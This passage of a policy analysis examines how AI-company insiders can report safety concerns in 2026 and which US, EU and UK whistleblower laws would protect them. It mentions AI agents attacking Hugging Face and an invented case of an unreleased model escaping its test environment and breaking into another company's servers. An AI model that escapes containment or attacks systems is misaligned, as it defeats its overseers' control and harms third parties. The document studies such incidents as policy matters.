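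The second channel is an Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) portal, linked from the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. These mostly involve harm that has already happened. According to Counsel Stack, the office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. LawAI adds that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that both it and the attorney general need access to specialised expertise.

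New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has gone further than California's agencies in asking for reports. She has invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to use her office's confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. But the powers Mondaq lists are mostly for enforcing data security and hacking laws and, from January, the RAISE Act. If a report described conduct that was dangerous but legal, she might be able to do little except publicise it.

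### Can anyone in the US government assess a technical report?

CAISSI (called CAISI until recently), the Commerce Department centre that evaluates the safety of new AI models, has the right expertise for handling such reports, but it is small. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Independent en Español, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also lost staff, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. It doesn't appear to have a channel for whistleblowers, and Legal 500 notes that there is no clear, safe way to report AI concerns to the federal government.

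Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings to please the industry, while others think being close to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. A researcher's more immediate worry would be not knowing who would read her report.

The government also tests some models before release. In June 2026 President Trump asked companies to voluntarily give it access up to 30 days beforehand. By mid-September the White House had not published the testing framework, and neither the government nor the companies had to disclose the results or who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An employee with an alarming result may therefore be unable to find out whether federal testers already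 know about it.

### Congress, the press and the public

Members of Congress can question a model's developer, and committees can issue subpoenas, though members can't test the model for weapons capabilities themselves. Kodama and Chen point staff to a list of support organisations kept by the House of Representatives' whistleblower office. Psst also helps insiders talk to Congress.

An insider who sends documents to Congress loses control over them. The Constitution protects members from being sued for what they say in a debate or hearing, even if they read out a trade secret. In 2024, the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter to the SEC reached the press through a senator's office. Publicity helped in that case because the letter was about contracts, but it could have been dangerous if the letter had contained instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards. At a first meeting, the researcher should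 therefore describe the finding without explaining how to reproduce it.

Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* explains that journalists can receive documents from anonymous sources through SecureDrop, a system run by the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Psst can take a tip to a reporter who specialises in the subject, and that it first checks whether the source is using a work device or network. That check matters more now because, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network, new monitoring by employers has increased the risks for potential sources in technology. A personal phone isn't always safe either, since OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock theirs before dismissing them.

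A responsible reporter will want proof and may ask other experts to check it, each of whom could also leak it. A source who withholds the proof protects the public from its misuse, but the reporter may then publish nothing, or publish a story that readers can't check.

People who address the public directly, as Jacob Coxon did, usually avoid exposing dangerous information by disclosing very little, which also leaves readers little to check.

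### When the evidence is itself dangerous

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Suppose a tester finds that a model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in making a nerve agent. Her most convincing evidence is her questions and the model's answers, but these could also help someone make the agent. This is one reason LawAI warns against laws that would protect every disclosure.

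Security flaws raise the same problem, because proof that thieves could steal a model's weights may show them how. Publishing some of this evidence may also be unlawful, because the details may be trade secrets, or classified if the researcher learned them while working with the government.

The simplest way is to report the finding but not the method. William Saunders did this in 2024 when he told senators that engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its access controls, without explaining how. The tester could name the model, the type of weapon and the number of colleagues who had repeated her result, and leave out the questions and answers. But if the company replied that its own tests had found nothing alarming, the public couldn't tell who was right. If she were anonymous, readers couldn't judge her record either.

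Even a finding reported without details shows malicious users which model to try. People who discover flaws in ordinary software often give the maker time to fix them before publishing. That could work for a chatbot whose safeguards the company can update quickly, but not for a model whose weights the company has already published.

A researcher could give the full evidence only to people equipped to handle it. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) recommend a designated government hotline or office, partly so that companies can trust it to keep their trade secrets from rivals. Ideally, its staff would have experience with sensitive AI security information and could repeat her test. The public would have to trust these officials. If they examined the model and did nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether the researcher had been wrong or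 the officials too timid, and she couldn't prove her case without publishing the details she had tried to protect.

A government can also disclose that it has received reports without publishing the reports themselves. California's attorney general will do this in annual summaries, which must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to Counsel Stack. The number of reports will be hard to interpret on its own, because an increase could mean that the models have become more dangerous or that more employees have heard of the hotline.

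A whistleblower can help an inquiry verify a document later without publishing it now. She can run the document through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publish only the string. If she later gives the document to an inquiry, investigators can repeat the calculation and confirm that she hasn't changed it. A match would show that the document existed when she published the string, but not that its contents are true. Her employer might also take the string as proof that she had kept a confidential file.

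A better check would be for an independent evaluator to repeat the test privately and publish only whether the result held up. METR did something similar in August, when it examined how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and published its conclusions. An evaluator can often test a model already on sale without the developer's help. An unreleased model is harder to check because the company controls access, and a company that disputes its own tester's findings has little reason to invite someone else to confirm them.

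## Which of the 2026 warnings would the law have covered?

None of the best-known public warnings of 2026 would clearly have qualified for whistleblower protection in the United States. A law protects a disclosure only if the speaker, the content and the recipient all qualify. The people who warned about AI in 2026 mostly addressed the public, and none of the main US whistleblower laws for private companies lists the public as a recipient.

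The table applies these conditions to Jacob Coxon's thread, Evan Hubinger's reply to it and the signing of "Pacing the Frontier". It also includes two invented cases:

- **The evaluator (invented).** A safety evaluator works for a frontier developer in San Francisco. During a test, an unreleased model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers, but injures nobody. She tells California's attorney general.
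- **The unpaid tester (invented).** An academic tests the same developer's models without pay. She learns of the escape and tells a committee of Congress.

Each answer in the table is about retaliation by the AI company. No court has ruled on any of these cases, and the table is an analysis of the laws' text, not legal advice. "Unclear" means a court could reasonably decide either way.

| Case | California's whistleblower laws | Current federal whistleblower laws | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | US labour law on collective speech | EU or UK law |
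|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's thread | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Hubinger's reply, while employed | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected if he supervises staff | Not protected if he works in the US |
| Signing "Pacing the Frontier" | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Unclear; supervisors and executives not protected | EU: not protected. UK: unclear for staff who work there |
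| Evaluator tells California's attorney general (invented) | Protected, if she reasonably fears mass harm | Unclear if her company has federal contracts; otherwise not protected | Unclear | Not protected | Not protected |
| Unpaid tester tells Congress (invented) | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected, unless free access counts as pay | Not protected | Not protected |

### Coxon's thread

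None of the laws compared here would have covered Coxon's thread, though not always for the same reason. Under SB 53, the simplest problem is that the thread was addressed to the public. Luskin's article on Tech Policy Press says the law protects covered employees who "warn the public", but the statute's text, as FindLaw reproduces it, lists only the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company as recipients.

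If Jacob Coxon had sent the same words to the attorney general, he would have had to show that he was a covered employee. A pretraining researcher probably isn't one, but Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he moved to safety research a week before he resigned. LawAI thinks SB 53 probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, so he may have been covered for that week. He would have had to write during it, since the law doesn't mention former staff.

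The content of his thread would also have been a problem, because SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific danger. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he predicted AI systems would soon be able to hack almost any target and acquire real power, but such systems did not exist yet. Anthropic's lawyers would also have quoted his statement that he had not seen the company compromise safety.

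The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover Coxon as a former employee, but it would not protect his disclosures to the public. AIWI wants Congress to add an exception for public disclosures when other reports would be futile. Coxon would have a good argument for futility, because Anthropic's leaders already knew what he thought and several of them shared his fears. He would still need to describe a danger specific enough to qualify under the bill, so even the amended version might not have protected his thread.

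The Croatian news site Dalmacija Danas calls Coxon British in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. His nationality probably makes no difference, because whether UK employment law covers someone depends mainly on where they work, and he seems to have worked in San Francisco.

### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger has a much better claim than Coxon to be a covered employee, since he leads the research meant to keep Anthropic's future models under control, but he posted his reply publicly on X. Human extinction, which he gave a 10% chance, would far exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths. However, he said that current models pose no such threat, so a court might find the danger not specific enough.

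He could argue that a public post also reaches the attorney general and his managers, who are all on SB 53's list. A court would probably reject this, because if a public post counted as a report to everyone on the list, the list would exclude nobody.

An earlier report inside the company might help him more. Suppose he had told his manager the same thing in August, in enough detail to qualify, and Anthropic dismissed him after the post. He could claim that the August report contributed to the dismissal, and Anthropic would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him for the post alone. It might succeed, since SB 53 doesn't protect the post, but he would at least have a case. A researcher who plans to speak publicly is therefore better protected if she has already made a detailed report to someone on the list.

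Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk higher than Hubinger did, at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, Free Press Journal reports. SB 53 would treat his public estimate the same way. The First Amendment would not help either of them, because it restricts governments, not private employers.

### What labour law adds when staff speak together

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who take part in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Unlike the whistleblower laws, it has no list of approved recipients, so it can protect a statement to the press. In August 2023 the National Labor Relations Board broadened what counts as concerted activity, rolling back a narrower 2019 decision, according to OnLabor (2023). A later Board could narrow the definition again.

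More than a thousand people signed the July statement, which was clearly concerted activity, but it is much less clear that they signed it for mutual aid or protection. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may appeal together to legislators about matters that affect them as employees, but accepted that some causes are too remote from their jobs to be protected. The signers asked the US government for tools to pace AI development and did not mention pay, hours or working conditions.

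A signer could answer that the statement is about automating AI research, which is the signers' own work, and that many of them could lose their jobs if a machine took it over. But the concern given in the statement is that people might lose control of the resulting systems. In a similar case, *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the Board held that the Act did not protect nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions.

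Criticism of an employer's product is riskier still. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes, because the leaflets did not mention the labour dispute behind them. A group of researchers who called their company's models dangerous might lose for the same reason. They would have a stronger case if they also complained that managers were making them approve models without enough time for testing.

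The Act excludes supervisors, so Dario Amodei could not use it, and Hubinger probably couldn't either if he directs his team's work. The exclusion applies to many of the people whose signatures gave the statement its authority.

The Board can also take years to enforce the Act, and employees cannot sue under it themselves. SpaceX dismissed eight employees after a 2022 open letter that, according to their attorneys, protested Elon Musk's "inappropriate, disparaging, sexually charged comments on Twitter". In January 2024 a regional director of the Board accused the company of illegally interrogating, surveilling and retaliating against workers (Fortune, 2024). On 9 February 2026, more than three years after the dismissals, the Board dropped the case without deciding whether they were lawful. It cited an opinion from the National Mediation Board, which handles labour relations at railways and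 airlines, that SpaceX's engineers fell under that agency instead.

The engineers' letter concerned how their chief executive behaved at work, which gave them a better argument than the July signers would have. Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026) adds that the Board signalled it would avoid future cases against the company. Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX, so its researchers may have no access to the Board either, although the opinion concerned engineers at a rocket company and might not extend to them. Other employers could also challenge the Board's structure as unconstitutional, as SpaceX did, and the law firm Proskauer notes that such challenges remain.

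Signers in California may have another protection. State law forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and California's Supreme Court held in 1979 that these include supporting a cause as well as a party or candidate. Asking the US government to support an international agreement looks political in that sense. If a company had dismissed an engineer in San Francisco for signing, her strongest claim might have been under this law. The law would not excuse her for revealing confidential information, but the statement contained none.

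In the UK, a signer would have to show that the statement gave enough facts to indicate a danger. The statement alone is probably too general. Some signers added comments that came closer to meeting this test. One, a Google DeepMind employee quoted by Zvi, wrote that "we cannot yet test" whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters. A tribunal might accept this as information because it describes the present state of testing. The signer would still have to meet the UK's stricter conditions for speaking to the public.

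### The evaluator who tells the attorney general

The invented evaluator has the strongest claim under SB 53. Her job makes her a covered employee, the attorney general is one of the recipients the law lists, and she is describing something that happened. But the escape must also point to a risk above the law's threshold for deaths or damage. If the model broke into a well-defended company, she could reasonably believe that it could do the same to a hospital network. That would be harder to argue if it only reached a nearby unprotected computer.

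Her company may not have to tell the state about the escape, because it injured nobody and any deception by the model may fall under the exception for tests designed to provoke deception. The definition of catastrophic risk in Public.Law's copy of *Labor Code section 1107* has no such exception. SB 53 can therefore protect her for reporting an escape that the company may not have to report.

LawAI points out that the law lets covered staff use a large developer's anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but protects them from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for that belief. An evaluator with a sincere but poorly supported fear could use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified and punished her. LawAI also notes that the state's labour commissioner can fine an employer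 no more than $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower protections.

The pending federal bill would cover far more people than SB 53 but might protect this evaluator less. Its reference to "the Attorney General" presumably means the US attorney general. That probably doesn't matter, because the bill also allows reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", without specifying a federal one, and California's attorney general runs such an agency. It is harder to establish that her employer failed to respond appropriately. If it stopped the test, warned the other company and rebuilt the test environment, it could argue that it had responded well, whereas under SB 53 the only question is whether a danger remains.

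Current federal law might protect her if her company has government contracts, but it is unclear whether the contractor statutes cover disclosures about a model the government never bought.

### The unpaid tester who tells Congress

The tester knows the same facts and has chosen a recipient that the federal bill names. But California's whistleblower laws protect employees, and she isn't one, so SB 53 would not help her even if she had gone to the attorney general.

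The federal bill restrains only someone who pays "any compensation" for a person's work, and the developer pays her nothing. She could argue that free access to an expensive model is a form of compensation, particularly if the developer gave her usage credits that it normally sells. The word "any" supports her argument, but a court might see the access as a tool she needed for the work rather than compensation for it.

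The bill would probably still stop her university from dismissing her over the report, even at the developer's request, but the developer could still end her access or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

The EU Directive covers volunteers, so if the tester were in Paris, she would not need to show that anyone paid her. But Congress is not one of the authorities that receive reports under the Directive, and the escape of an unreleased model may not breach the AI Act. UK law generally doesn't protect volunteers.

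### Do public warnings need legal protection?

None of the US whistleblower laws in the table covers public warnings about lawful conduct, and the bill pending in Congress wouldn't change that. EU law protects a warning only if it concerns a breach. UK law and US labour law might protect some of these warnings, but only under conditions that are hard to meet. Five cases that weren't chosen at random can't show what share of all warnings the law covers.

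Whistleblower laws mainly provide a remedy for retaliation. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger appears to have alleged any, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July statement, so a wider law would have given these people no claim.

That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the table leaves out people who stayed silent out of fear. On the July statement's first day, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff signed it, according to a count that Zvi reproduces, which uses LinkedIn for the number of employees. Many of the others may have disagreed or not yet seen it, and nobody knows how many wanted to sign but were afraid to.

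The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn may be a better test of the gap, because their letter links the dismissals to a fear of raising concerns. OpenAI denies the connection. If the company did punish Mikita Balesni for talking to an outside researcher, SB 53 would not cover that conversation, because outside researchers are not on its list. His protection would depend on what he had told people inside OpenAI and whether it described a specific danger.

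A law could protect public warnings without protecting leaks. Connecticut already forbids private employers from punishing employees for speaking on matters of public concern, unless the speech substantially interferes with their work or their working relationship with the employer. Under such a law, Hubinger would have a plausible claim if Anthropic dismissed him for his reply. Anthropic could argue that it cannot work with a head of alignment science who tells the public the company has no plan. A court would then have to decide whether his reply had substantially interfered with the working relationship or had only embarrassed the company.

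## Do warnings and whistleblower laws change what companies and governments do?

Research on corporate fraud shows roughly who exposes it, what encourages them and how they suffer for it. There is much less evidence on AI. In 2024, insiders and the press got OpenAI to drop its exit terms. In September 2026, Congress responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation with a rush of statements and proposals, but had passed no AI safety law by early December.

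### Who exposes corporate fraud, and why

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with assets of at least $750 million. The researchers started with 2,171 securities lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, removed the small and weak ones, and read about 800 news items per case to find who first exposed each fraud. Among the frauds that management did not reveal itself, employees exposed 17%, as many as the SEC (7%) and auditors (10%) together. The press exposed 13%, but its share rose to 24% when frauds with larger fines and settlements were given more weight. Journalists may matter most in the biggest cases, yet the main US whistleblower laws for private companies don't protect employees who report to the press.

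Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers can keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers from a company that defrauded it. These rewards are most relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found that neither regulation nor flatter management explained the gap. Healthcare also had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits, which is evidence against the usual objection that rewards encourage them.

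Legal protection had no visible effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report fraud, the share of exposed frauds that employees revealed fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues suggest that a protected job is a small reward for someone whose colleagues shun her, and worthless if the company goes bankrupt. But this is weak evidence against the law, because the data end in 2004 and include only 27 employee whistleblowers. Auditors' share also rose from 6% to 24%, which would reduce the employees' share even if just as many employees spoke up.

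Reports inside companies are far more common. In favour of internal channels, AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which used data from a company that provides such systems. Stubben and Welch summarised an earlier draft, covering more than 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They compared companies one standard deviation apart in how much they used their systems, roughly the gap between an average company and one that just makes the top sixth. Over the next three years, the heavier users had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

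Good management could still explain both the reports and the smaller number of lawsuits. Companies with weak governance used their reporting systems less, as did companies whose accounts suggested that managers were manipulating earnings.

### What whistleblowers lose and gain

In the fraud study, 82% of the employees who gave their names said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. That is about 14 of 17 people, which is a tiny sample.

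Like Beri and Baker's sample of famous whistleblowers, the fraud study includes only cases that became public. It would miss a tester whose manager quietly fixed the problem, or one whose employer frightened her into silence. A better study would follow everyone who reported a concern at a group of companies, including people whose reports changed nothing.

The SEC's award programme shows that some reports get results, because the agency pays only for information that leads to a successful case. In financial year 2025, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. One of them received about $2 million for information about a possible ongoing investment fraud, which led the agency to open an investigation. The agency received about 27,000 tips that year, including about 12,000 from two people. It denied awards to 275 people. It also reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had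 waited too long to report.

The total the SEC awards varies so much from year to year that an employee deciding whether to risk her career can't rely on a reward. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the agency awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, over four times the 2025 total for almost the same number of people. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) counts more than $88 million for 25 people by August of the 2026 financial year. That comes to about $3.5 million each, well above the 2025 average of about $1.3 million, so it is unclear how Wang calculated the historic low.

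### Which findings apply to dangers that have not happened yet?

The finding about access to information probably applies to AI. Employees learn about fraud through their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it, and the same is true of alarming test results. The finding about personal harm to whistleblowers probably applies too, since a company can dismiss or isolate a researcher whether she reports fraud or a future danger.

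The evidence on rewards is less useful, because a danger that breaks no law produces no fines or recovered money to share with a whistleblower. Congress could fund rewards from general taxes, but an official would then have to decide which warnings deserved one before anyone knew whether they were right.

It would also be hard to measure whether warnings about future dangers work. Dyck and colleagues could count frauds because the frauds eventually came to light. But if a tester persuades her company to delay a model and no disaster follows, she may have prevented one, or the model may have been harmless all along. Researchers could learn more from near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face, by asking whether any staff had warned of the problem beforehand and what their managers did.

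### Do AI staff know and trust their reporting channels?

The evidence is mostly anecdotal. AIWI and Wilson et al. cite interviews and anonymous survey answers, which show that some staff distrust the reporting channels but not how many do.

A larger survey would help only if it reached typical staff. A whistleblower support group mostly attracts people who already have a concern, and people who answer an employer's survey may doubt that it is anonymous. Suppose 50 people at a company with 4,000 staff answer a support group's survey, and 40 of them distrust the company's channel. That is 80% of the respondents but 1% of the staff, and the other staff might have different views.

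### What Congress did after Coxon resigned

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. Within days, dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, called for a new federal regulator and "kill switches" to shut down AI systems that behave dangerously. Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, proposed a special session of Congress. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff."

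William Saunders made more specific allegations than Coxon, under oath, to a Senate subcommittee in 2024, but drew a much smaller response. Coxon reached a far larger audience, and he spoke after a summer in which AI agents had attacked a real company. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the article, thought Coxon's warning was the first time most politicians had heard from an AI researcher.

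Some of the reaction was hostile. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports President Trump's AI agenda, dismissed the calls for regulation as "naked political activism". If voters come to see warnings from AI staff as partisan, whistleblower bills that now have support from both parties could become harder to pass.

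The most serious negotiations were between Cruz, the Senate's Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September Gold reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), the senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. They were also considering how the government could block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court.

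The same part of the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If those laws included SB 53, a federal law prompted partly by whistleblowers could have reduced what some California staff were able to disclose safely.

On 14 September, the day he called the fears a hoax, Trump said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he would not sign a new law. Senators John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley had separate bills on kill switches, a ban on superintelligence and AI safety, but none had a vote scheduled (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By 29 September the main negotiations had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall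 out in Senate*).

On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. Five individuals also signed, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner. They argued that the summer's AI incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" demanded a strong response (ARI, 2026). At a minimum, they wanted binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They mentioned whistleblower protection only at the end, among other measures that deserved attention.

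Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many of the 56% may have been thinking of local building projects rather than the risk of extinction from AI.

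More than two dozen House members have since joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response, Lau and colleagues report. Cruz hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. On 4 December, there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

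### How much of this did the warnings cause?

Some of the proposals were under way before Coxon resigned. According to The Straits Times, Thune said in July that his bill would address catastrophic risks, and six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits the same month. Governor Newsom signed California's law on auditing AI systems the day after Coxon's post, but the legislature had already passed it.

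The Hugging Face attack could also explain much of what happened after Coxon's post. Hawley asked OpenAI about the attack in a letter on 9 September, and several other lawmakers had sent similar requests in previous weeks. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the same day, after some of its agents had gone rogue. Coxon described METR's report on the attack as a moment of shock, so the attack may have influenced Congress partly through him.

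His clearest effect was on timing and attention. Lawmakers who rarely joined debates about AI spoke up within days of his post, and an attack that became public in July doesn't easily explain why they all did so that week. It is much harder to credit him with the contents of the Senate draft, because negotiators were already working on a bill and he had proposed no specific legislation.

The effect on company leaders is less clear. Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, and other leaders soon agreed with him. But Amodei and Sam Altman had already raised the idea of pacing development in July. Coxon and Evan Hubinger may have made it awkward for Anthropic to stay quiet, but they didn't have to change Amodei's mind. AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September after the leaders' calls, so if the calls were meant to advertise AI's power,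 they didn't impress investors.

| Change | What insiders did | Other likely causes | Evidence that insiders caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its exit terms, 2024 | Refused to sign; company documents reached the press | Few | Strong |
| Many lawmakers call for AI rules, September 2026 | Coxon's thread and Hubinger's reply | Hugging Face attack; approaching elections | Fairly strong for the timing |
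| Company leaders call for a slower pace, September 2026 | Coxon's thread, Hubinger's reply and the July statement | AI incidents; some leaders' existing views | Mixed |
| Senators draft a bill on catastrophic risk | Coxon's thread added pressure | Work already under way in July | Weak |
| California's law on auditing AI systems, September 2026 | Coxon's thread came after the legislature's vote | Earlier work by legislators | None for Coxon |

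### Why the change at OpenAI was easier

The clearest case of AI insiders changing a company's behaviour came in 2024, when they exposed a term in OpenAI's contracts and the company withdrew it within weeks. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to media coverage and note that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. Anthropic promised to drop its own non-disparagement clauses soon afterwards, perhaps to avoid similar embarrassment.

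But the change cost OpenAI very little, since by its own account it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Slowing the development of new models, by contrast, could cost a company billions of dollars and let competitors overtake it. Turner campaigned against Google's Pentagon contract with a specific complaint and the support of many colleagues, but Google signed it anyway. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these suggest that publicity works best when the company can fix the problem cheaply.

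It is too early to judge the new whistleblower laws by their results. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Lawmakers paid unusual attention to AI staff in September, but Legal 500 still described the federal bill as pending in early November.

### Should worried staff leave or stay?

A researcher who resigns can speak more freely and stops contributing to work she considers dangerous. She also gives up access to test results and the chance to object before a launch. If she hasn't yet reported the danger to one of the recipients listed in SB 53, she may lose that law's protection.

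Near and Miceli borrowed the distinction between exit and voice from the economist Albert Hirschman, who warned that exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. Suppose a company has ten safety reviewers, four of whom would object to a risky launch. If three of those four resign and their replacements are less worried, managers have only one objector to overrule next time. The public gets three warnings, which may justify the loss if they lead to a law, but probably not if they lead only to a week of news coverage.

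How much a resignation harms safety depends on the job the person leaves. Coxon spent almost all of his time at Anthropic on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so the company's safety work probably lost little when he left. Mrinank Sharma led a team that built defences against misuse. If his replacement is less skilled or less worried, his departure may have made Anthropic's models slightly more dangerous, and his letter gave the public little information to offset that.

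Staying also has risks, because a researcher with valuable equity and friends on the team can always find a reason to wait for one more launch. Anyone who stays to have influence can test this by occasionally asking which decisions she has changed. If she can't name one after a year or two, the argument for staying is weak.

Hubinger showed that staff can sometimes speak out without leaving. But his example may not help junior staff, because dismissing its head of alignment science would embarrass Anthropic much more than dismissing an engineer few people have heard of.

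Dyck and colleagues think Sherron Watkins's experience at Enron suggests that employees best protect their reputations by changing jobs quickly without blowing the whistle. A researcher who does that avoids a fight with her employer, but neither the company nor the public learns why she left.

### Could leaks make companies more secretive?

OpenAI's search for the source of the Astra leak led it to three safety researchers, whom it dismissed for reasons they dispute. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns.

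Companies might also respond to leaks by letting fewer staff see sensitive results. It is unclear whether any company has done so because of the 2026 leaks, but evidence on fraud gives some reason to worry that this would reduce reporting. Dyck and colleagues found that access to inside information raised the chance that a given group would expose a fraud by 15 percentage points, although the effect disappeared when they gave larger frauds more weight. Employees were also less likely to expose fraud in industries with more layers of management. If only five people can see a model's results on a weapons test, fewer people can notice a mistake, and anyone who reports it is easier to identify.

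Some restrictions would still make AI safer, especially tighter control of model weights. A company can limit access to weights and training code while letting all its safety staff read the results of dangerous-capability tests, with any instructions for making weapons removed. Restricting the test results would do less to prevent theft of the model than restricting the weights, and would be more likely to keep the company's staff from learning that the model is dangerous.
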